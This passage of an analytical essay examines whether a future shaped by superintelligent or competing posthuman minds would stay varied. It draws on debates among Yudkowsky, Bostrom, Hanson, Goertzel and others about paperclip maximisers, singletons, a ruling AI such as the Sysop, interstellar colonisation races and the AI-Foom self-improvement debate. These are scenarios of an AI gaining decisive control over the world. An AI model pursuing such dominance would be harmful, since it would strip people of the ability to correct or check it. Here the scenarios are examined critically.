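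Yudkowsky's claim about "most possible" minds is weaker than it sounds, because people who build a mind will try to give it goals they like, rather than pick one at random. The important part of his argument is therefore the fragility claim, that a near miss can be as bad as a random choice. He thought that human values have several parts, and that losing any one of them might ruin the future even if the rest remained. He illustrates this with thought experiments and refers readers to his many other posts for the full defence. The stars example supports him on boredom, since removing a single feature of the goal makes a mixed universe uniform, but it doesn't show how likely builders are to leave that feature out.

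Yudkowsky's bad futures are also not all simple. In one of them, a mind with no experiences keeps making genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He thought such a universe might as well not exist, but it would keep acquiring new structure. In a good future he described, strange beings trade unimaginable goods and form alliances for purposes that humans couldn't understand. By 2009, he thought a posthuman society could stay varied, but only if something powerful wanted it to.

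### Intricate machinery and changing goals

A goal that takes one line to state may still require a lot of equipment. Yudkowsky's standard example is a mind that wants only paperclips. It would need mines, factories, spacecraft, computers, ways of repairing them all, and enough knowledge of physics to design them. In the forum discussion *On the fragility of values*, one participant pointed out that things nobody is trying to maximise can still appear in large quantities. People today produce a lot of carbon dioxide without aiming to.

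The force of this objection depends on how much of the world the machinery occupies, and for how long. Paperclips last, so when the raw material ran out, the mind could turn most of its factories into paperclips too. The world would then be most complex during construction and simpler afterwards. A goal that requires continual activity, such as sustaining a pleasant experience or calculating more digits of π, would need its machinery for as long as the energy lasted. But one good factory design would work almost everywhere, and the copies would add as little complexity as the repeated modules of the pleasure machine. The objection is therefore partly right, in that the end state might be as complex as an industrial civilisation, which is far more complex than a paperclip, but there would still be only one strategy.

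A more basic objection is that the goal might not last. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher, raised it in *Superintelligence*, an essay about Bostrom's book of the same name. He drew on the idea of "open-ended intelligence" from David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. On their account, an intelligent system pursues goals but also reworks them, invents new ones, and may suddenly abandon a long-held one. It can even change the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Goertzel compared this to child development, in which a mind gets better at what it already wanted to do and also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", so nobody could keep one fixed while the other grew.

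If they are right, a mind would outgrow the goal of making paperclips before it became capable enough to fill the universe with them. Goertzel had debated a version of this example in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found. Goertzel thought it very unlikely that a superintelligent mind would organise itself around "such a stupid goal".

Yudkowsky had already considered the suggestion that such a mind would notice that its goal was wrong and rewrite it. He answered that the mind would have nothing to judge the goal by except the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and changing its goal rarely does. This is a good answer for a mind that really is a maximiser, but Goertzel argues that a mind need not maximise a fixed quantity, and that the most capable ones probably won't. He granted that the worry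 had some logical foundation, but complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often presented a possible outcome as a likely one. He gave no calculation for his own "very unlikely" either. He relied on an analogy with children and evolution, neither of which was designed to keep a goal.

Changing goals would not guarantee variety. A single mind that switched from making paperclips to making postage stamps would only replace one pattern with another. Distance might do more to create variety. A mind spread over many light years can't consult all its parts before each decision, so if each part revised its goals in response to local events, their goals would gradually diverge. The parts would then be separate powers and might start to compete.

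### The race for empty stars

Hanson had already modelled competition of this kind when Bostrom counted him among the optimistic defenders of variety. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how selection would waste most of the available resources if a civilisation spread between the stars with nobody in control. Bostrom had probably read it, since Hanson announced the paper to the mailing list that March and thanked Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney and Leitl for their comments in the version of 1 July.

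In the model, a "seed" is a ship that carries whatever is needed to start a colony, and an "oasis" is a place with resources, such as a star. A seed lands, its colony grows, and the colony launches more seeds towards stars further out. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that the expansion continues long enough for selection to take effect. He also assumed that technology no longer improves. Nobody enforces property rights over an uninhabited star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

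On the list, Hanson gave a reason for that last assumption. Frontier colonists already move at the highest speed they can sustain, so anyone who gets ahead of the others is very hard to catch. The resources needed to catch up rise roughly exponentially with the size of the lead.

The main result depends on one quantity. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and let *A* be the number that must set out for one to survive the journey on average. The colony can then expect to found

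*G* = *N* / *A*

new colonies, as long as the stars ahead are empty. *N* rises if the colony waits and grows before launching. *A* rises with the length of the journey, and it also depends on how fast the ships fly and how well they withstand dust and radiation.

Suppose that each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so *G* is 2. That is more than the colonists need to avoid dying out. A lineage that leaves each star earlier, when it can launch only 600 seeds, will still found 1.2 colonies for every one it had before, and it will reach each new star sooner. After enough generations its descendants will be ahead of everyone else. Another lineage can then overtake them in the same way, by leaving even earlier or by flying further before it stops. This continues until nobody can go any faster without dying out, which happens when *G* has fallen to 1.

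At a stable frontier, therefore, only one of the seeds launched from a star founds a new colony. A colony that launches a million seeds can expect to lose 999,999 of them. This can happen even if nobody prefers it, because colonists who dislike it expand more slowly and others reach the empty stars first.

Losses on this scale make sturdy ships extremely valuable. If the chance of destruction per unit of distance is constant, using ships that can travel twice as far at the same risk reduces the number needed from *A* to √*A*. When *A* is a trillion, a million of these ships can replace a trillion ordinary ones, so a colonist would spend up to a million times as much on each. If the ships could travel twice as far again, a thousand would be enough.

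The colonists who remain at the frontier are those who care mainly about remaining there. In Hanson's model, they are infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the frontier. Those who fall behind still want to catch up, because he assumes that they keep their ancestors' preferences, and they have little interest in building a civilisation that lasts.

Most of what each colony produces goes into ships that never arrive. Other resources go unused because taking a star apart or collecting most of its light might take too long to be worthwhile for colonists who have to keep moving. Hanson compared the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggested that a wave like this might have passed the solar system long ago, which would explain why astronomers see so much matter that no one appears to be using.

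This is a strong argument that competition at the frontier would leave only one strategy, because average speed alone determines which colonists stay there. The many colonies would be independent but share one way of life. However, Hanson assumed some of this uniformity by giving every colony the same technology and, in most of the analysis, the same preferences. The model shows what selection would favour in a very long race under those assumptions, but it does not settle how far this applies to the rest of space.

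### Behind the frontier

Nearly all of the settled volume would eventually lie behind the frontier. If settlers have filled a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light years, and the race affects only the outermost 10 light years, it affects about 3 per cent of the volume. At a radius of 10,000 light years, the share is 0.3 per cent.

Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked in March 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see. The July paper didn't include such a model. Hanson wrote in it that perhaps its most serious omission was the possibility that slower colonists with very different preferences would follow the first wave and use what it had left behind.

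He did give a rough idea of how much room later waves might have. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a later wave from the same origin travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space. At 90 per cent it would cover nearly three quarters. If each wave used resources that the previous one had passed over because they grew too slowly, each would be following a different strategy.

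There is also reason to doubt that selection at the frontier would make everyone a permanent racer. It acts on what reaches the next star, so what happens at a star after the last seed has left doesn't affect the race. Suppose one lineage launches every seed it can and then settles down to use the starlight. It travels as fast as a lineage that abandons the star. Selection at the frontier would neither favour nor remove this habit, and the settlers would end up with most of the territory. They might still compete with each other for it, but speed would not be the only thing that mattered.

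The length of each journey also affects how much selection can change the colonists. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, notes that the journeys in Hanson's model are short, so many generations pass and selection can act many times. Long-range settlement involves few generations, and competition might favour different strategies. If each ship travelled an enormous distance in one journey, the last colonists might want much the same things as the first. This would preserve variety if the first colonists valued it, but it could equally preserve a single obsession.

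### Minds that only work

Competition could also change a society that never left the solar system. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways competition might eliminate everything people care about while still producing intelligent and complex forms of organisation.

In one scenario, uploads replace more and more of their mental functions with specialised modules they buy, because these work better. There may be no reason for the most efficient combination of modules to resemble a human mind, or to be conscious at all. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humans joke, dance, play and fall in love because doing so helped their ancestors to reproduce, or at least didn't hinder it much. Bostrom saw no guarantee that this would remain true, and the fittest future minds might do nothing but hard, repetitive work.

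Suppose two kinds of upload can each double their resources in a year if they reinvest everything they earn. One kind, the workers, does this. The other spends 5 per cent of its earnings on enjoying life, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.95 each year. If both start with equal shares, the workers will own 99 per cent of the total after about 180 years, for the same reason that Hardin's second depositor ends up with all the money.

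The minds that enjoy life also become richer, since their resources nearly double each time. Their share of the total shrinks, but they keep what they had until growth stops and the two groups have to compete for a fixed supply. So the danger is greatest in a society that can no longer grow, unless the workers take the others' resources by force before then.

The calculation also assumes that enjoyment brings in no resources. Bostrom considered that it might, because much human art and humour may have evolved to show off abilities that are hard to fake. Some of this might survive if minds still needed to impress each other, but he did not think anyone could count on it. Minds that could inspect each other's code would have less need for display, and any displays that survived might not be ones that anyone would value.

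The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, gave the general form of the argument. People competing for something get a chance to do better by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper while the others disappear. In the end everyone has given up the thing they valued, and nobody has gained an advantage. Alexander called this a "multipolar trap" and, drawing on a poem by Allen Ginsberg, personified it as Moloch, the god of child sacrifice.

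One of his examples is a colony of rats that spend their time making art on an island with plenty of food. They breed until they number ten thousand, the most the island can support. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it soon dies out.

Alexander gave four reasons why human life isn't like this yet. First, people have had resources to spare. Second, there are physical limits; for example, a woman can have only about one baby every nine months. Third, companies and governments have to please customers, workers and voters to some extent. Fourth, people coordinate through laws, customs and institutions to stop each other from making harmful sacrifices. He expected technology to weaken the first three. Minds that can copy themselves would have no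 nine-month limit and would soon use up spare resources, and companies would no longer have to please workers once machines did all the work. He thought technology might help with coordination, but doubted it would help enough.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of several replies, objects that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish would change his conclusion. The criticism is reasonable for his examples from present-day society. People do keep agreements when they could gain by breaking them, and a few who are willing to punish cheats can make cheating not worthwhile for the rest. The objection is less reassuring over a long period, because selection also acts on the remaining 5 per cent. If unselfish minds do worse, they will become rarer. If their cooperation makes them stronger as a group, they may become more common. The outcome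 depends largely on whether they can keep the selfish from sharing the benefits.

Bostrom and Alexander have not shown that competition would produce a simple society, even if they are right about what it would destroy. A society without art or enjoyment could still contain thousands of specialised kinds of mind, each supporting itself in a different way. Bostrom himself imagined a society full of structures more intricate than anything that exists today, with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. Many different strategies may survive competition. It would leave a single strategy only where success depended on one measure, as it does on speed at Hanson's frontier, or where one kind of mind was better than the others at everything.

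### Putting someone in charge

These writers mostly agree that large-scale coordination would stop the competition. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants use space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. He noted that coordination in nature is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on a larger scale they compete. Bostrom (2004) argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of mind did well, and that this would require a singleton.

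Alexander proposed a Gardener, a superintelligence that would rule the universe in the interests of human values. He thought protecting only part of the world would fail. A country that banned dangerous technologies and put human welfare ahead of profit would still face rivals that did neither. It would have to spend more and more on its defences, become like its rivals, or lose to them. The Gardener would therefore have to rule everything and be strong enough to prevent any competitor from arising.

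The argument about a single goal also starts with a universal ruler that no one can challenge. If Yudkowsky is right about boredom, a Gardener with almost all human values could still fill the universe with one repeated experience, and no rival would be left to do anything different. Alexander knew his proposal was a gamble. He expected that, without an extraordinary effort to prevent it, either a superintelligence would optimise some arbitrary thing, or emulated humans who could copy and edit themselves would compete until they had no human values left. He thought only a ruler who shared human values could prevent both.

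Dividing power among many independent minds could keep a single mistake, such as a ruler with the wrong goal, from ruining everything. But those minds could then race each other to settle uninhabited star systems, and each would have a reason to give up whatever slowed it down.

A central power could enforce only a few rules, such as a ban on seizing unclaimed stars, and otherwise leave people alone. This would avoid both dangers if the power stayed within its limits, but even a narrow rule may require a great deal of force. If chasing cheats takes exponentially more resources as their lead grows, the authorities have to stop them before they leave. They would need agents at every star from which someone could launch a ship, and those agents would have to be stronger than anyone living there. Whether the agents then left the inhabitants alone would depend on what they wanted, and on whether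 agents light years apart kept wanting the same thing.

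## Two views that reject the choice

Yudkowsky answered Bostrom's post within the hour and did not accept either view it described. Bostrom had been working on an idea that fits neither position, a world with a single power at the top and any amount of variety beneath it.

### Maximally complex or maximally simple

In a short reply, Yudkowsky argued that posthuman society would be either "maximally complex" or "maximally simple". If it had any tradeoffs or checks and balances, they would differ from the ones people know.

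Yudkowsky argued that humans perceive differences and evolved to compete where opposing forces nearly cancel out. A small difference between two animals changes how many offspring each leaves only under those conditions. A slightly faster gazelle escapes more lions than a slower one, but a lava flow kills both. Minds that evolved this way see a universe of rival agents in which every force meets roughly equal resistance. They hardly notice that unopposed forces could have been different. Life can arise only where there is no overwhelming force and no positive feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction, and Yudkowsky thought such places rare and fragile. He concluded that speculating about events after the Singularity requires giving up the basic human picture of what the world is made of.

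Yudkowsky's argument resembles Bostrom's about artificial life, except that dull places go unseen because they contain no observers, rather than because designers discard them. The argument is sound as a warning. If observers can exist only where forces balance, every observer will find balance nearby, however common or rare such places are. Long experience of checks and balances is then weak evidence about how common they are elsewhere.

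But weaker evidence for balance is not evidence against it. A posthuman society would also not start from a random point in the universe. It would grow out of one of the balanced places, so Yudkowsky needs some reason to think it would leave. He had offered one that September, when he argued that some generation must eventually face either the Singularity or extinction. He wrote that the world was "dynamically unstable" and that positive feedbacks were destabilising it further. Even if he was right, something unstable need not go to an extreme, just as a ball balanced on a hilltop rolls off at a touch and comes to rest in the valley.

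He is right that the hearts of stars are too extreme for life, but this example counts against him because a star like the Sun is extremely well balanced. Gravity pulls its gas inward while the pressure of the hot gas pushes outward. If fusion in the core speeds up slightly, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows again. If fusion slows down, the core contracts and heats up until fusion recovers. This negative feedback has kept the Sun shining fairly steadily for about four and a half billion years. Nothing lives in the core because the temperature there is about 15 million degrees, not because its forces are out of balance. Biased observation can't explain this example away either, since astronomers see vast numbers of steady stars with no known observers near them.

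The star does support Yudkowsky's other claim, that any checks after the Singularity may be unlike the ones people know, since nothing in daily life resembles the balance inside the Sun. The day before, Yudkowsky had described another unfamiliar tradeoff. He suggested that even with unlimited computing power, a Singularity might not be able to remake itself completely, because its software would still have inertia. It would face "hard choices for optimization" and have to economise on choices instead of resources.

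The limit on how fast people can have children depends on human bodies, and copying would remove it. The delay in a signal from Neptune depends on the speed of light, which, as far as anyone knows, will limit every society that spreads through space, however intelligent. Yudkowsky allowed for this second kind of limit on 19 November, when he guessed that individuals would exist after the Singularity only if moral concerns overrode efficiency, or if something like the speed of light kept the parts from communicating well enough to reach maximum efficiency.

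"Maximally complex" also needs a measure. By Kolmogorov's measure, it would mean something like a hot gas, which Yudkowsky can't have intended. On measures that rate cities highly, nobody knows what the maximum would look like. The claim that nothing lies between maximal complexity and simplicity is even harder to defend. It would require a tipping point above which complexity keeps producing more complexity and below which simplicity spreads until nothing else is left. Such a world is possible, but Yudkowsky gave no mechanism for either the growth of complexity or the spread of simplicity.

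The same evening, Finney described how a state between the extremes might last. He started from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's belief that life evolves "to the edge of chaos". Early life may have had many systems of heredity that produced innovations for a while and then lost the ability. A system that happened to preserve the conditions for further evolution would have outlasted the others, and its descendants would have taken over. Finney suspected that something similar had happened to cultures.

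He called this speculation and was still not confident about variety after the Singularity. If posthumans reproduced and competed in a fundamentally new way, he expected a simple strategy to dominate at first. Complexity might evolve much later, after many kinds of posthuman had formed and multiplied, if they reproduced and varied at all. On this view, a society could be simple in one period and complex in another, so a forecast would have to specify which period it covers.

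### One at the top, many below

On 8 September 1998, ten weeks before the exchange began, Bostrom objected when Yudkowsky attributed a "noncompetitive ecology" to him. He quoted his earlier definition of a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so only physical nature and its own standards constrain it. This definition allows competition inside a singleton, and Bostrom wrote that a singleton could choose to contain "a tooth-and-claw ecology".

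On 22 November Bostrom was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. About an hour before he sent *Delicate complexity?*, he listed what he had in mind. A singleton didn't need a unified mind and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. The idea had more to do with "global efficiency", so it was incompatible with Hanson's wasteful race for the stars. Bostrom left open what a singleton would be efficient at. Its goal might, for example, be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

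The fullest version is *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), an essay that appeared in a journal in 2006. Under its definition, the single agency at the highest level must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

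These versions describe slightly different sets of worlds. A sole ruler that wasted everything it owned would meet the September definition but fail the November test of efficiency. The essay requires only the ability to solve global coordination problems. A ruler can have that ability without using it, so the essay allows both the wasteful ruler and the tooth-and-claw ecology.

The essay also uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone follows because its followers give each other preferential treatment, or a set of values that all advanced cultures have come to share. How much variety a singleton allowed would depend partly on which form it took. A moral code leaves room for any way of life that obeys it, but shared values leave less because people who want fundamentally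 the same things can differ only in matters that those values don't cover.

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a machine, its inhabitants might rarely notice it, and it might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase their diversity if that served its own goals. But the definition of a singleton doesn't guarantee any of this, and according to GreaterWrong's entry on the term, a singleton might destroy civilisation when it came to power.

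### A noncoercive world government

On 29 November another member of the list, Peter McCluskey (1998), replied that "Noncoercive world government" was an appropriate name for what Bostrom had described. McCluskey thought the oddness of the phrase probably reflected "the difficulty of satisfying all your desires". Bostrom answered that not being coerced is different from having all your desires satisfied. He seems to have taken "your desires" to mean those of the people being ruled, but McCluskey more likely meant the qualities Bostrom wanted a singleton to have.

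Bostrom's example still answers part of the objection. If people exist as uploads, the singleton could arrange their world so that they are physically unable to harm each other, steal each other's property, or forcibly stop others from forming voluntary communities. A shared computer works a little like this, since one user can't open another's private files even when nobody is guarding them. The singleton would therefore rarely need to threaten people with force, or use it, as ordinary governments sometimes do to enforce their laws.

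Someone still has to set the permissions, though, and whoever sets them can do to the inhabitants everything the inhabitants can't do to each other. The objection is also stronger against Bostrom's point about efficiency. A colonist who rushes to an uninhabited star attacks nobody and takes nothing that anyone owns. But if enough colonists did the same, they would start the race that Bostrom said was incompatible with a singleton. A singleton can tolerate almost any way of life except one that would let its followers challenge it, so it would have to stop them. It could claim every empty star and treat the colonists as thieves, but they might reasonably regard the claim as coercion.

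### Permission and rivalry

Variety inside a singleton lasts because the ruler wants it or doesn't mind it, whereas variety among independent powers can last regardless of what they want, because none of them can eliminate the others.

Most of the advantages that Bostrom's essay lists for a singleton come from avoiding ways the second arrangement can fail. Independent powers may enter arms races, which could end in extinction and are expensive even if they never lead to war. They may burn up the resources of space in Hanson's race. One state, small group or person may get a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Independent powers would also struggle to change which traits succeed, which is Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution.

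A singleton could apply it to the uploads that do nothing but work. In the earlier example, the workers' resources doubled every year, while those of uploads that spent a little on enjoyment grew by a factor of 1.95. The singleton could tax each group's resources every year at 5 per cent multiplied by the group's share of the world's resources. A group that owned everything would pay 5 per cent, and one that owned very little would pay almost nothing. When the workers own nearly everything, their resources grow by a factor of about 1.90 after the levy, so the others gain on them. The two groups balance when the workers hold about three quarters of the total. A flat levy of 2.5 per cent on the workers alone would make the two groups grow equally fast but would not restore the balance after a disturbance.

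A ruler could therefore protect a way of life that would disappear if left to compete. Dividing power among a hundred independent rulers doesn't secure this protection, because the weaker communities in each territory still depend on their ruler's permission. The powers may also become more alike. *The Future of Human Evolution* points out that mental modules built to a common standard could communicate and cooperate better, making them more productive and creating pressure to standardise. Several standards might survive if other modules specialised in translating between them.

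The main danger on Bostrom's list is that a singleton might turn out bad. States can turn bad too, but a bad singleton affects a whole civilisation. Suppose any ruler has a one-in-ten chance of ruining whatever it controls. With one ruler, the chance of losing everything is one in ten. With eight independent rulers of equal territories, the average loss is still a tenth, but the chance of losing everything is one in a hundred million. This assumes that the eight fail independently and don't destroy each other. If they have a one-in-five chance of a war that destroys them all, the single ruler is safer on both counts. Sandberg made the same point more loosely when discussing the political system in the novel *Aristoi*, saying that having many enlightened despots makes the risks smaller but that these "will never vanish".

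Bostrom also described how other states limit the damage when one fails. They may overtake it or intervene, take in people who leave, pass on their technology, or give its reformers an example to follow. None of this would help against a bad singleton. He suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce the danger. That would help if one society stagnated, because its people could move or copy their neighbours. It would help less if the singleton itself went wrong, since it could close the borders between the societies or abolish the societies.

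Members of the list had argued about this before Bostrom's essay. By March 2000 Yudkowsky was defending something much like a singleton with variety inside it. He described the Sysop, the ruling machine that Sandberg criticised the following year, as an operating system that would keep its inhabitants as free as possible. Den Otter (2000) replied that operating systems can be enemies too, citing his experience with Windows 95. He preferred an "Assembly of Independent Powers", whose members would keep the peace for fear of mutual destruction.

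Yudkowsky asked what a group of minds could do that a single mind could not. Den Otter answered that a group would provide redundancy, which he thought sensible when so much was at stake and humans would do the initial programming. Yudkowsky put the chance of success with a Sysop between 10 and 70 per cent, and an upload's chance of winning a struggle for supremacy at one in a thousand at most. Den Otter found the first estimate reasonable, if somewhat optimistic. He objected that the second assumed a fight to the death, and argued that highly rational powers would probably make a deal instead. Neither had measured anything, and the comparison depends almost entirely on whether deterrence would hold.

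In 2001 Sandberg argued that guarding a society would limit how varied it could be. A protective ruler would have to handle about as much information as everyone it protected. As these people became more complex, the ruler would have to either grow with them, until most of the society's resources went into monitoring, or limit their growth. He also thought that some threats were probably undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. A ruler that insisted on complete safety would have to confine people to a small part of what was possible.

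Brian Atkins (2001), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops under it. He thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as its most complex inhabitant. He expected its cost to be relatively stable, like that of electricity or government today, because it could remember its assessment of anything it had examined and might send copies of itself to new places.

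Atkins is more convincing if the ruler blocks harmful acts directly, as in Bostrom's example of the uploads, because it then doesn't need to know who will attempt them. Sandberg is more convincing if the ruler has to predict what people will do. Uploads that can't hit or rob each other can still deceive each other, and a ruler can't block all conversation. If it tried to catch dangerous ideas before they spread, it would have to study each unfamiliar way of life separately, and it could reduce that work by allowing fewer ways of life.

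Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. A less stable singleton might not keep permitting variety. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each century that it withdrew permission, the permission would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. A perpetually stable singleton could protect variety for as long as it existed if it was tolerant, but nobody could correct it if it was intolerant from the start.

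Inhabitants would be safer if they controlled the ruler, and Bostrom accepted that they or their elected representatives might decide its goals. But uploads can copy themselves, so if every mind had one vote, the group that copied itself fastest would soon have a majority and could vote to stop protecting the others. Giving each community a fixed share of the votes would prevent this, though someone would have to decide at the start which communities got a share.

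## Whether success brings diminishing or increasing returns

If growth became harder for whoever was ahead, small ways of life could last without a ruler to protect them, but if it became easier, one group might end up ruling everybody without having planned to. Researchers who study the origin of life use an equation that covers both cases. They used it to work out which of several self-copying molecules would survive together in one vessel, and found that this depends mainly on a single exponent.

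### One equation, several outcomes

The equation describes types that compete for shares of a fixed total, as the depositors do in Hardin's bank. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry has studied it with various colleagues since the 1980s. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, write the rate at which each share changes as

*k* × *x*^*p* − *x* × *φ*

Here *x* is the type's share, *k* is its efficiency, and *φ* is the total growth of all the types. The first term is the type's own growth. The second term reduces every type in proportion to its share, so that the total stays the same.

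The exponent *p* determines how a type's size affects the growth rate of each unit. If *p* is 1, size has no effect. If *p* is below 1, each unit grows more slowly as the type gets larger, which is diminishing returns. If *p* is above 1, each unit grows faster as the type gets larger, which is increasing returns.

When *p* is one half, a fast type with *k* = 2 and a slow type with *k* = 1 settle at 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the total, whatever shares they started with. Each unit of a type grows at a rate of *k* divided by the square root of *x*. If the slow type falls to 1 per cent, each of its units grows at a rate of 10, while each unit of the fast type grows at about 2, so the slow type recovers. At 80 and 20 per cent, units of both types grow at about 2.24, so their shares stay constant.

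When *p* is 1, each unit of the fast type grows at a rate of 2 and each unit of the slow type at a rate of 1, whatever their shares. The fast type's share therefore approaches 100 per cent. A small starting share only delays this, and going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent takes about nine units of time.

When *p* is 2, each unit grows at a rate of *k* times *x*, so size matters as much as efficiency. If the two types start with equal shares, the fast one wins. But a slow type that starts with 70 per cent grows at 0.7 per unit, against 0.6 for the fast type, and eventually takes everything. The slow type wins if it starts with more than two thirds and dies out if it starts with less. If two types are equally efficient, the one that starts with the larger share wins.

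Szathmáry called the outcome when *p* is below 1 "survival of everybody", in contrast to the usual "survival of the fittest", which occurs when *p* is 1. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, call the outcome when *p* is above 1 "survival of the first". Szathmáry's term, "survival of the common", is more exact, because the equation includes each type's share and efficiency but not when it arrived. Arriving first helps a type only by giving it more time to become common.

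Other exponents give the same three outcomes in milder or more extreme forms:

| Exponent *p* | What happens to the slow type |
|---|---|
| 0 | It settles at 33 per cent |
| 0.5 | It settles at 20 per cent |
| 0.9 | It settles at 0.1 per cent |
| 1 | It dies out |
| 1.1 | It wins only if it starts with more than 99.9 per cent |
| 2 | It wins only if it starts with more than 66.7 per cent |

As with strategies A and B earlier, types can coexist with very little variety. This can happen even when the exponent is one half, if one type is much more efficient than another. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012) point out in *The monetary growth order* that a tenfold difference in efficiency then becomes a hundredfold difference in numbers. The effective number of types, weighted by their shares, is then about 1.02.

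When *p* is well above 1, newcomers have almost no chance. If *p* is 2, a new type that starts with a millionth of the total must be about a million times as efficient as the established one to displace it. Researchers have proposed this kind of growth to explain why life settled on a single genetic code and never replaced it. A posthuman society with increasing returns this strong could get stuck with an early, mediocre way of life, even if its members kept inventing better ones.

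### Why the molecules coexist

An exponent of one half has been observed in the laboratory. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski found that a piece of DNA six bases long could help assemble copies of itself from two halves. A strand can act as a template only while it is single, but it tends to stick to its own copies. As a strand becomes more common, more of it is therefore bound in pairs that can't act as templates.

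Meszéna and Szathmáry show that coexistence depends on which strands pair with each other. If each strand pairs only with its own kind, a common type slows its own growth but not that of rare types. If strands pair equally readily with any other strand, the common type slows the growth of all types by the same proportion, so the fitter type still grows faster and eventually replaces the less fit one. Coexistence again requires Chesson's condition that each type limit itself more than it limits the others.

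The same distinction applies to minds. If energy becomes scarce for everyone, all growth slows, but a mind that uses energy twice as efficiently as its rivals still gains on them. If a mind's own size slows its growth, perhaps because its distant parts become harder to coordinate, its rivals get some relief. Predicting which minds will survive therefore requires knowing whose growth will slow, not just that growth will slow.

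The equation also overstates how easily types coexist. When *p* is below 1, a type's growth per unit becomes infinite as its share approaches zero, so no type can die out, however inefficient it is. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás, Szathmáry and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by modelling the pairing of strands directly. In this model, a rare strand seldom meets its own kind, so its growth per unit has a ceiling. A newcomer can get established only if that ceiling is higher than the rate at which the existing community is growing and being replaced. This limits how many types can coexist, and supplying more raw material lowers the limit.

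They also added a strand that doesn't stick to its copies when they meet, and so grows exponentially. Once this strand is established, any increase in the total consists entirely of it, and the amounts of the other types stay the same. For example, if there are 100 units of the others and 10 of the exponential strand, and the total rises to 1,000, there will still be 100 units of the others but 900 of the exponential strand. This can happen even if it copies itself more slowly than they do. Random fluctuations in the environment may then wipe out the others.

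If the model carries over to societies, one group that escaped diminishing returns could take over a varied world without attacking anybody, by taking all the new growth. But *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) shows that a type with diminishing returns can exclude one that grows exponentially. To succeed, the exponential type must grow faster, while it is still rare, than the types already there.

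### The firm that improves its own tools

Nobody has measured the exponent for minds that improve themselves, as chemists can for a strand of DNA. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite the economist Brian Arthur's generalisation that firms based on natural resources have diminishing returns, while firms based on knowledge have increasing returns. A society of software would depend on knowledge more than any society so far. But knowledge is easy to copy, and a firm can't build much of a lead if its rivals copy its discoveries.

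Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, ten years after the mailing list exchange. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts on whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which makes tools that help improve other tools. Some of these form loops, as when better computers help engineers design better chip factories, which make better computers. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and repeats the loop until it can enter and dominate most industries at once. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

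Hanson thought bursts of mutual improvement were common but usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky answered that a firm would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He thought farming, which was also on Hanson's list, set too low a standard.

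The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even travelling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

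Engelbart's failure is evidence against a small team of humans outgrowing the world, but weaker evidence against machines doing so. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky stressed what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the way earlier successes make later ones easier together explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity" and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of human toolmakers.

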